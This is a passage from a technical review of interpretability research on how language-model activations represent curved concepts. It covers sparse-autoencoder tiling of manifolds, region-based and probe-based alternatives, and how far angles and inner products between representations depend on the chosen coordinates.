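where $S$ is the small set of concepts present and $\mathcal M_i$ is the shape for concept $i$. Each shape fits into a flat region with only a few dimensions, $k_i$ of them.

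The view that features are directions is the special case in which every shape is a ray, a half-line from the origin. Every point on a ray is a multiple of one vector, so $m_i=x_i w_i$, and the formula becomes the usual weighted sum of representation vectors. Olah's definition of a multi-dimensional linear feature also fits the formula if a curve and its enlarged and shrunken copies count as one shape. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula because it is precise enough for proofs and for artificial data with known answers. They don't claim that real networks obey it.

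A circle is a one-dimensional manifold but spans a plane, so $k_i=2$, where $k_i$ is the number of directions needed to span the shape. The number of small tiles needed to cover the shape depends on the number of coordinates along it.

### Three ways to cover a circle

Consider a circle of radius 1 and an SAE whose latents can't be negative. Four latents, one for each end of the two axes, are enough to rebuild it:

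$$(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)=[\cos\theta]_+(1,0)+[-\cos\theta]_+(-1,0)+[\sin\theta]_+(0,1)+[-\sin\theta]_+(0,-1),$$

where $[a]_+$ is $a$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. At most two latents are active at any point, and the reconstruction is exact. Bhalla and colleagues call this compact capture, because one small group of latents works as a coordinate system for the whole shape.

In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the shape. Suppose there are seven latents, one per day of the week, and only one may fire at a time. The reconstruction is exact at the seven days. A point halfway between two days is 25.7 degrees from the nearest latent's direction. That latent's optimal activation is $\cos 25.7^\circ\approx0.90$, which leaves an error of $\sin 25.7^\circ\approx0.43$. Seventy latents would reduce the error to about 0.04, but each would cover only a short arc.

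How much the error of 0.43 matters depends on the concept. If the weekdays are seven discrete states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, hardly any activations lie halfway between them, so seven latents lose almost no information. The error matters more for temperature and hue, which have meaningful intermediate values.

Dilution is a redundant version of this tiling. Suppose 24 latents are spaced 15 degrees apart and each fires over a sixth of the circle. Four latents then fire at every point, and the set of active latents changes gradually as the point moves. The reconstruction can be excellent, but no small group of latents covers the circle, and at every point several latents respond to nearly the same part of it.

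An L1 sparsity penalty favors using more than four latents, although the gains shrink quickly. With four latents on the axes, their activations add up to $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, or 1.27 on average. With eight evenly spaced directions, an ideal encoder could reconstruct each point exactly from the two nearest ones, and the average total would fall to 1.05. With 24 directions, it would be 1.01.

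### When good reconstruction implies capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for compact capture. Suppose a shape lies in $k$ dimensions, apart from a constant offset, and the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span exactly those dimensions. Suppose also that any two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$, and that the SAE reconstructs the shape with small error. Then an ideal sparse search through the dictionary can represent the whole shape with those $k$ directions, also with small error.

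The conditions are hard to meet. For a circle, all cosines must be below $1/3$. For a curve in six dimensions, like the one for character counts, they must be below $1/11$, or about 0.09. Even a random dictionary of the usual size for Gemma 2 2B doesn't meet the lower limit. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right $k$ directions, which training has to find.

The theorem also assumes an ideal search that can use negative coefficients, so two directions are enough for a circle. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions for a circle centred on the origin, or four if they lie along the axes. The four-latent solution also breaks the rule about similar directions, because opposite directions have a cosine of −1. The theorem identifies a favourable case, but doesn't predict what training will produce.

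### Forty-eight known shapes

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 shapes in 128 dimensions. The shapes were six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips and line segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

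Their capture score keeps only a few latents, chosen so that their directions account for as much of one shape as possible, and measures how well those latents rebuild that shape's contribution. The score was highest when about four latents were active at a time, and fell with fewer or more. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents and each shape broke into fragments. With many more, several redundant latents fired at each point. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, places dilution between shattering and compact capture, based on how widely points on a shape share latents. Compact capture is in the middle when the three are ordered by the number of active latents.

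The test shows that one SAE design can pass through all three regimes, but its scores can understate how well an SAE captures a shape. A perfect four-latent code for a circle would score only 0.5 when the test allowed two latents, because the two kept latents would miss every negative coordinate. The data are also easier than a real layer in one respect. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as shapes that together need more dimensions than the space has, but these 48 shapes need only 126 of the 128 available. They overlap because they are placed at random, although the space has enough room to separate them.

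### What happens in a language model

The realistic test used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Five types of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) were trained on 500 million tokens, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as dimensions, and those that explained more than 85% of the variance were analysed. The activations for the shapes came from prompts in which one concept varied, such as a temperature, a person's age, a year or the hex code of a colour.

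None of this produced compact capture. As Goodfire allowed more latents, the reconstruction of a shape kept improving well past the shape's number of dimensions. Opposite pairs of latents could explain needing twice as many latents as dimensions, but Goodfire describes diluted groups as often having about ten times as many. Individual latents mostly covered local regions of a shape. On the temperature curve, for example, Goodfire found a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat at the other.

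The results for years were more complicated. Bhalla and colleagues plotted how strongly the top ten latents of each SAE fired for each year. Most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The years form a helix in this layer. If the helix winds round once per decade, then 1957, 1967 and 1977 lie above one another, and a latent that fires for them covers one connected strip, even though the years are scattered on a timeline. A label such as "years ending in 7" would describe this latent accurately but would not reveal the helix.

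Different types of SAE also divided the same shape differently. Around the weekdays, the regions where different TopK latents fired most strongly were separated by angle, while the L1 SAE's regions had straight boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis of SAE assumptions would suggest. The boundaries between latents partly reflect the SAE's design, so they shouldn't be read as boundaries in the model.

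These results suggest that dictionaries spread a curve across several latents rather than lose it. As more latents contributed, their combined reconstruction came to resemble the original shape, but in straight-edged pieces. For the days and colours, projecting activations onto the span of only three well-chosen latents recovered the shape best, but the researchers needed labels to choose those three. A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance over all text could also still miss a particular shape, because that shape may account for a tiny share of the total.

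Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains several disappointing results with SAEs. If a latent covers one patch of a curve, strengthening it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, and a label based on it describes only that patch. This is plausible for concepts like temperature, but it can't be the whole explanation, because absorption and the failures in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data occurred even though every feature was a straight direction.

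### Finding the latents that belong together

If a shape is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to find which latents belong to it. Clustering latents by the cosine between their directions worked for Engels and colleagues' circles in GPT-2, but latents for the same shape don't have to point in similar directions. When latents capture a circle compactly, their directions are perpendicular or opposite. When each weekday has its own latent, the cosine is 0.62 between neighbouring days but −0.90 between days three steps apart.

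Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents fire together. Simple correlation is misleading, because two latents can be correlated only through a third. Latents for French spelling and French place names, for instance, may fire together simply because both tend to fire in French text. To separate direct from indirect links, they use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

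$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other given the states of all the others, and it is zero when the two have no direct link.

The couplings between latents are positive in compact capture, where the latents fire together, and negative in shattering, where they exclude one another. Because both patterns reveal a group, the method sorts latents by the size of the coupling and ignores its sign. It then keeps only groups whose activity has few dimensions, as one would expect of a single shape.

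In a comparison of five similarity measures, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure (how often one latent fires given that another does) separated the groups most clearly. These two did about equally well, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the Ising model. The cosine between directions and ordinary correlation both failed to separate the groups. The test was small, with three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature).

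Without using labels, the method recovered groups in a BatchTopK SAE for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues present the method as a way to generate hypotheses like this one.

Goodfire calls grouping latents after training "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to parts of several shapes, which blurs the pattern of joint firing. The problem is worst for diluted shapes, the kind Goodfire found in Llama, which have a mixture of positive and negative couplings and don't form clean groups. The number of couplings is also large, since the SAE's 32,768 latents form about 537 million pairs. Goodfire says it is working on new architectures designed to find shapes directly.

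### Could curves use up the dictionary?

Tiling would be a more serious problem if it kept an SAE from learning other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as allocating latents among features. If a curve is common enough, using another latent to cover it slightly better may reduce the average loss more than using that latent to represent a rare feature for the first time.

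Their calculation assumes that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra tiles keep helping for a long time. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

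$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple on-off features, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends largely on the shape. On hollow spheres in many dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre, adding latents kept reducing the loss of small SAEs, even at 10,000 latents or more. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a positive and a negative latent for each axis, as in the four-latent code for the circle.

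A likely reason is that tiles depend on a threshold. If a latent fires when the activation's dot product with its direction exceeds 0.9, then on a circle of radius 1 it fires within 26 degrees of that direction. At radius 2 the range widens to 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 the latent never fires. A threshold that makes a neat tile at one radius therefore fails at another. The radius corresponds to a feature's intensity, which varies in real features, such as the cone-shaped weekday features of Engels and colleagues. Michaud and colleagues regard this variation as probably the best argument that curves don't use up the dictionary's latents.

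Their attempts to measure the risk in real SAEs were inconclusive. The firing frequencies of latents in Gemma Scope fall with exponents of 0.57 to 0.74, which they took to suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is $1+\alpha$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Neither estimate of $\alpha$ is reliable, because splitting and absorption distort how often latents fire.

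They also looked for latents in Gemma Scope with nearly identical directions, which dense tiling should produce. Only 10 to 100 latents in some of the SAEs had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours had all stopped firing. This is evidence against very dense tiling but not against the kind in Llama, because neighbouring latents on a circle don't reach a cosine of 0.97 until there are about 26 of them.

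Varying intensity made the toy SAEs learn a few axes, yet the Llama SAEs spread shapes over many latents. Each toy SAE had only one shape to learn, while a language model's SAE has to represent thousands of concepts, many of which occur together. Real curves may also ripple through extra dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how this would affect an SAE.

### Regions as units

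Other researchers avoid the grouping problem by replacing directions with larger units. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few local directions of its own. The method, a mixture of factor analyzers, dates from the 1990s. It describes an activation in region $r$ as

$$h\approx\mu_r+W_rz,$$

where $\mu_r$ is the centre, the columns of $W_r$ are the local directions, and $z$ gives the position relative to the centre. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible, without labels.

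Researchers fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One region in Llama centred on the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees and historic registers. A curved concept spans several neighbouring regions, each with its own flat coordinate system. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, as rated by a language model.

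Shafran and colleagues ran a benchmark to test whether the units match variables that a model uses. It includes city attributes from RAVEL and a multiple-choice task in which the variable is the position of the correct answer. A supervised procedure picked the useful units from each unsupervised method. The table includes distributed alignment search (DAS) for comparison.

| Model | Variable | SAE | Regions | DAS |
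|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

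The regions beat the SAEs on every variable. Part of the lead may come from the training data, because Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions for this test to the benchmark's own training prompts. The local directions mattered for some variables but not others. With the centres alone, Gemma's scores on the city attributes hardly changed, but its score for the answer position fell from 80 to 39.

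One way to steer a model is to move its activations part of the way towards a region's centre. Compared with adding an SAE direction, this roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except in an early layer. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results. Moving towards a centre also weakens everything else in the activation, which is a drawback if the aim is to change only one concept.

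Regions have that drawback because, if an activation is a sum of several shapes, a region's centre corresponds to a combination of their values. Covering seven weekdays and twelve colours with centres alone would take $7\times12=84$ regions, one per combination, whereas a dictionary could use $7+12=19$ directions and add them. Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this point for methods whose units are fixed points in activation space. Local directions reduce the problem because they let some concepts vary within a region. Still, a mixture of factor analyzers that Bhalla and colleagues trained for comparison explained only about 55% of the variance in their Llama layer.

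Regions also take more parameters. With 32,000 regions of ten directions each, the centres and directions for Llama contain over 1.4 billion numbers, about five times as many as an SAE with 32,768 latents. In return, each activation has a short description, usually one region and ten coordinates.

### Curves as units

If labels are available, researchers can fit the curve itself. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, extends the ordinary linear probe. For release dates, the Manifold Probe looks not only for the year but also for other functions of the year that a linear probe can read. It chooses a smooth function $f$, a probe vector $w$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

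$$\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-w\cdot h_i-b\big)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the year for example $i$. It requires $f$ to have a fixed amount of variation, since otherwise $f=0$ would be a perfect solution. It then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For months on a circle, the first two functions would be the cosine and sine of the month's angle.

A second regression finds the representation vector $u_k$ that goes with each function. Together they give the curve,

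$$\phi(z)=\sum_k u_k f_k(z).$$

The method uses separate vectors for reading and writing, and it can recover a curved shape even though every step involving the activations is linear.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The first function the probe found was close to the year itself, and adding further functions turned the line into a curve. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, five of them roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions picked out single states, which a probe for latitude and longitude alone would have missed.

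To steer the model, Modell added points from a three-dimensional version of the time curve to the activation at the end of a title, then asked for the release year. The interventions made the model more likely to answer with years near the target. They worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no noticeable effect from layer 20 onwards. It's hard to know how much the curve's bends contributed without the same experiment along a single straight direction. The method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation. Songs from 1965 and 2015 differ in more than their date, so the fitted curve may include traces of genre or style.

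The Manifold Probe's main drawback is that it may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for a large model. The steering experiment also took about 100 hours of GPU time. The probe can map a concept that someone already has in mind, but it can't discover new ones. SAEs and regions can, but they split the curve into separate pieces.

### How to settle the dispute

The evidence so far suggests that dictionaries of directions spread curves over many latents, but nobody has shown that they preserve everything the model needs. A direct test would use a concept that varies continuously, such as temperature, and split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error. Researchers would swap the reconstruction alone between prompts with different temperatures, then do the same with the error. If swapping the reconstruction changed the model's answers almost as much as swapping the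 whole activation, even for temperatures between those that individual latents respond to most strongly, the dictionary would have preserved the curve. If much of the effect came from swapping the error, the dictionary would have lost part of the curve.

Testing whether a dictionary is a practical way to find curves requires a different experiment. Researchers could choose a set of labelled shapes in advance, hide the labels, and compare how well grouped latents and regions recover the shapes with the same number of parameters. To check Michaud and colleagues' worry, they could also count the latents devoted to each shape as the dictionary grows. If the count levels off near twice the shape's dimension, curves aren't using up the dictionary. If it keeps rising while known rare features stay missing, larger dictionaries of the same kind won't solve the problem.

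## Which angles and distances belong to the model?

Much of the evidence about representations consists of angles and distances. For example, researchers report that two concepts are orthogonal, or that consecutive weekdays lie close together. These angles and distances depend on the choice of measure, and they can differ between two networks that behave identically.

The arrows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, since their dot product is $1-1=0$. Stretching the first axis by 3 turns them into $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which are about 37 degrees apart, since the cosine of the angle between them is $(9-1)/10=0.8$. Suppose the next layer applies weights $(w_1,w_2)$ to the activation. Replacing these with $(w_1/3,\ w_2)$ cancels the stretch, so the altered network gives the same output for every input. The function the network computes therefore doesn't determine whether the two arrows are orthogonal.

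### What survives a change of coordinates

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes only redescribe the representation. The paper compares three families of change, all of the form $h' = Ah+t$. In an affine map, $A$ can be any invertible matrix. In a similarity, $A$ may only rotate, reflect and scale all directions equally. In an isometry, $A$ may only rotate and reflect.

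| Allowed changes | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Whether points lie on one line, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another | Angles, distances, the order of principal components |
| Similarities | The above, plus angles, cosines and ratios of distances | Lengths and absolute distances |
| Isometries | The above, plus lengths and distances | Individual coordinates |

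A claim that holds under more changes is stronger, but fewer quantities stay the same under all of them. Sparse autoencoders, for example, depend on how distance is measured because their training loss includes squared reconstruction error. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 makes errors along it count nine times as much, so training may produce a different dictionary.

Reading and writing a feature can take different vectors, and a change of coordinates also affects the two differently. A steering vector $v$ is a difference between activations, so it changes with them. A probe vector $w$ has to change the opposite way to keep its readings the same:

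$$v' = Av,\qquad w' = (A^{-1})^\top w .$$

If the steering and probe vectors are both $(1,1)$ before the stretch, they become $(3,1)$ and $(\tfrac13,1)$ respectively. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions no rule (except one that always returns zero) can convert probe vectors into steering vectors consistently under all invertible matrices. The conversion needs an inner product, a rule for computing dot products and therefore lengths and angles. Researchers who steer with a probe's weights, or compare them with a steering vector by cosine, have chosen an inner product, often without mentioning it.

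### Angles inside an attention head

In an attention head, this freedom is part of the architecture. The head's attention to an earlier token depends on the dot product $q\cdot k$, where the query $q$ comes from the current token and the key $k$ from the earlier one. Multiplying the first coordinate of every key by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every query by 3 leaves every $q\cdot k$ unchanged, although two orthogonal keys may now have a cosine of 0.8. More generally, any invertible matrix can be applied to the keys if its inverse transpose is applied to the queries. Many models also mark a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its queries and keys. This allows fewer such changes, but each pair can still be rescaled separately, so angles between keys remain arbitrary.

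The changes to the queries and keys cancel inside the head, so they don't affect the residual stream. Angles in the residual stream are also less arbitrary because most transformers rescale each residual vector to a standard length before a component uses it. Rotations are compatible with this rescaling, but stretching some directions more than others generally isn't, so it would change what the model computes.

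Yao and colleagues give a practical example. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity with other keys. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could therefore lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works, but they propose a distance that avoids the problem:

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2=\mathbb E\big[(q\cdot k_1-q\cdot k_2)^2\big].$$

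This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, taken over the queries that occur in practice.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's angles are facts about that model, since it has one particular set of weights. But these facts belong to the weights and the training run rather than to the function the model computes. To claim more, researchers have to show that the angles recur when they train the model again from a different random seed.

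### Choosing an inner product by meaning

The training objective doesn't determine angles and distances at the last layer either. The model scores each token $y$ by $h\cdot u_y$, where $h$ is the last-layer activation and $u_y$ is the token's output vector. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every activation by $(A^{-1})^\top$ can change angles and distances, but it preserves all the scores and therefore the training loss. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, therefore choose an inner product based on what concepts mean.

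They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since no word can result from both changes. Their causal inner product must make separable concepts orthogonal. Any inner product has the form $\langle a,b\rangle=a^\top M b$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product has $M=I$.

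Let $d_W$ be the output difference for concept $W$, such as $u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}$, and let $a_W$ be a vector to add to the activation. Adding it changes the log odds for $W$ by $a_W\cdot d_W$ and those for another concept $Z$ by $a_W\cdot d_Z$. To change $W$ alone, it must satisfy

$$a_W\cdot d_W>0,\qquad a_W\cdot d_Z=0\ \text{ for every separable } Z.$$

If $d_W^\top M d_Z=0$ for all separable pairs, then $a_W=M d_W$ meets both conditions. An inner product with this property therefore converts the vector that measures a concept into the vector that changes it.

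To find $M$, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across a vocabulary. Knowing that a randomly chosen word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, this means

$$a_W^\top\Sigma\,a_Z=d_W^\top M\Sigma M\,d_Z=0 .$$

Setting $M=\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces this to $d_W^\top M d_Z=0$, the original requirement. Other choices of $M$ also work. In a $d$-dimensional space, $d$ numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them.

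The four words can serve as a toy vocabulary:

$$\text{king}=(-3,0),\quad \text{queen}=(0,1),\quad \text{roi}=(0,-1),\quad \text{reine}=(3,0).$$

The gender difference is $(3,1)$ and the language difference is $(3,-1)$, the stretched arrows from before. The variance is 4.5 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, with no covariance, so $M$ is diagonal with entries $\tfrac29$ and 2. The new inner product of the two differences is $\tfrac29\cdot9-2\cdot1=0$. The steering vector for gender is $M(3,1)=(\tfrac23,2)$. Adding it raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves the log odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Adding the raw difference $(3,1)$ would raise the first by 10 and the second by 8.

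If someone stretches the output vectors, their covariance changes to match, so the causal inner product between concepts stays the same. This removes the ambiguity if the assumption about the vocabulary holds.

### The test on LLaMA 2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, including verb forms, gender, capital letters and translation between languages. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether that pair lined up with it. Pairs for 26 concepts lined up much better than random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

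Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The exceptions formed groups, notably among the verb forms and among the language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish capitalise similarly, whereas German capitalises all nouns.

The directions could also be used to detect concepts in text and to steer the model's output. The French–Spanish direction separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, but the gender direction didn't. After "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. *When Language Representations Interact*, a later study of 28 bilingual contrasts in three models, reports that languages are largely separable under this kind of inner product, though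 some dependencies remain.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) extends the approach to categories such as "animal" by giving each a vector $\ell$ with a definite length. A set of alternatives then forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner per alternative. For example, "mammal", "bird" and "fish" would form a triangle.

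For a category and one of its subcategories, the theory predicts

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0,$$

with the dot product taken after the change of coordinates that makes the causal inner product an ordinary one. If $\ell_{\text{animal}}=(1,0)$ and $\ell_{\text{mammal}}=(1,1)$, the step from one to the other is $(0,1)$. It adds something specific to mammals and leaves the animal component as it was. Differences between subcategories, such as mammal minus bird, should also be orthogonal to the animal vector.

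Park et al. report support for the theory in Gemma and LLaMA 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this kind of geometry to patterns in which words occur together, much as Karkada and colleagues did for the circle of months.

### Would random vectors look the same?

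The main objection is that random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, their cosines are typically about 0.02 in magnitude.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the published code on cases that shouldn't show a meaningful hierarchy. Categories of unrelated objects gave the same right angles and polytopes as animals did, and real categories still gave them when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors. "Joy" and "sadness" were orthogonal, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

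Part of the reason is that the inverse covariance "whitens" the output vectors, which means that it rescales them to vary equally in every direction. This pushes the vectors for individual tokens towards right angles. Suppose that six tokens have perpendicular vectors $a$ to $f$ of length 1, and that someone invents a category, "blegg", for the first three. With the scaling that Park et al. use, its vector is the average $(a+b+c)/3$. For a subcategory that contains only the first token,

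$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(a-\ell_{\text{blegg}})=\tfrac13-\tfrac39=0 .$$

The predicted right angle appears even though the category is meaningless. Golechha and colleagues use the sum $a+b+c$, for which this relation fails, but replacing the sum with the average fixes their argument. Real vocabularies have more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so the relation holds only approximately.

Finding that points form the corners of a polytope is no more informative, because a few random points in thousands of dimensions almost never lie inside the shape formed by the others.

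Park's group replied that some contexts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two can vary separately and needn't be opposites. They also shared new results with shuffled versions of the WordNet hierarchy, which the critics considered a much better control but which didn't remove their concern about steering. The choice of control matters here. If a random vector $r$ replaces the animal vector, then

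$$(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-r)\cdot r\approx-\lVert r\rVert^2,$$

because $\ell_{\text{mammal}}\cdot r$ is close to zero. With vectors of equal length, the cosine is about −0.71. As Lee and colleagues point out, the contrast with the near-zero cosine for real categories then mostly reflects the fact that $r$ has a length.

The objection greatly weakens the evidence from orthogonality, but not all the evidence from LLaMA 2. Chance would not explain why held-out word pairs line up with a shared direction, or why the overlaps occur mainly among related concepts. A nearly right angle counts as evidence only if it is closer to 90 degrees than the angles for shuffled categories of the same size.

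### What ordinary cosines can predict

Ordinary cosines can predict behaviour whether or not training determines them. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) studied the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers built each of 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms. The cosines between axes closely followed the correlations between the same scales in a survey where people rated 360 words.

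They then steered the representation of a word along one axis and asked the model to rate the word on another. The higher the cosine between the two axes, the more the rating shifted. For example, steering "piano" toward beautiful also shifts its rating on an axis that overlaps with beautiful–ugly. These side effects were much smaller in the larger model, but so were the intended effects.

Something can be soft without being beautiful, so the causal approach would treat these concepts as separable and make their vectors orthogonal. This is consistent with the steering result because the ordinary cosine predicts the side effect of adding a raw difference vector, while the causal inner product is meant to find an adjusted vector without it. In the toy vocabulary, adding the raw gender difference also changed the language, but adding $M(3,1)$ didn't.

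### Distance by effect on the output

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, base distance on what the model predicts. Two activations are close if they give similar probabilities for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between the probabilities under one activation and those under the other:

$$D(h\,\Vert\,h')=\sum_y P(y\mid h)\,\log\frac{P(y\mid h)}{P(y\mid h')}.$$

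With only two possible tokens, a step that raises the log odds of one token by 1 moves its probability from 50% to 73%, a divergence of 0.12. Starting from 99%, the same step moves it to 99.6%, a divergence of less than 0.004. Both steps cover the same ordinary distance, but the first changes the prediction more than 30 times as much.

For a small change $\delta$ to the activation, the divergence is approximately

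$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\operatorname{Cov}[u\mid h]\,\delta,$$

where the covariance of the output vectors weights each token by its current probability. The causal inner product uses the same kind of covariance but gives every token equal weight. Apart from the factor of $\tfrac12$, the two measures therefore agree on small changes when the model considers all tokens equally likely. As its predictions become more specific, they can diverge, since directions that affect only improbable tokens count for little in the output-based measure.

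It also matters for steering. Keeping the log odds of "King" over "king" constant doesn't keep their probabilities constant, because those also depend on every other token's score. To change a concept whose probe vector is $\beta$, Park, Nief and colleagues use a method they call dual steering. Among the activations with the required probe reading, they look for the one whose output distribution diverges least from the original. Moving to that activation shifts the average output vector, weighted by token probability, along $\beta$.

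They tested dual steering on Gemma 3 4B and on MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches images with text. When they changed "cat" to "dog" in the usual way, by adding $\beta$ to the activation, an image containing both animals temporarily became the best match. Dual steering moved probability directly from cat images to dog images. It also generally preserved unrelated predictions better, although ordinary steering sometimes did about as well when its vectors were average differences between activations. This success is partly to be expected, because one of the scores is a KL divergence much like the one the method minimises. Dual steering also did better on the ranking of unrelated outputs, which is a more independent check.

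The theory covers layers that feed directly into a softmax, but steering usually happens earlier in the model. A distance based only on the next token would miss information that the model keeps for later tokens, such as the distinctions between belief states that Shai and colleagues found, so an output-based distance in a middle layer would have to cover several future tokens.

### Comparing two networks

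Similarity scores between networks depend on the same choice of measure. Representational similarity analysis computes the distances between each network's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances. Suppose two networks store colour and shape on separate axes, as in the earlier example with red and blue circles and squares. One network stretches the colour axis by a factor of 3, the other stretches the shape axis by the same factor, and later weights in each network cancel the stretch. The networks compute the same function, but their distances have a correlation of −0.38.

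The score can also be too high. If the test pictures include only red circles and blue squares, a network that encodes only colour and another that encodes only shape have identical lists of distances. Adding a red square to the test pictures would make the lists differ.

Allowing all affine maps would fix the first problem but can make the comparison trivial. Yao and colleagues, citing Kornblith and others, note that a score that ignores all invertible linear changes can't distinguish two networks if each has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and its activations are linearly independent. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that capable models converge on similar representations. Depending on which changes are allowed, this claim ranges from nearly trivial on a small sample to almost certainly false if distances must match exactly.

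### Stating and testing a geometric claim

The claim "truth and sentiment are orthogonal in this model" leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it. A complete version would include the layer, the texts, and the other details that Lee and colleagues ask for in any claim of linearity. It would also specify whether the two vectors are for reading or steering, how the researchers computed them, the inner product, the changes of coordinates under which the result should hold, and the cosines that the same procedure produces for shuffled labels. It would cover every step of the analysis, since different steps can require different details. For example, a difference in means needs no inner product, but a cosine computed from it does.

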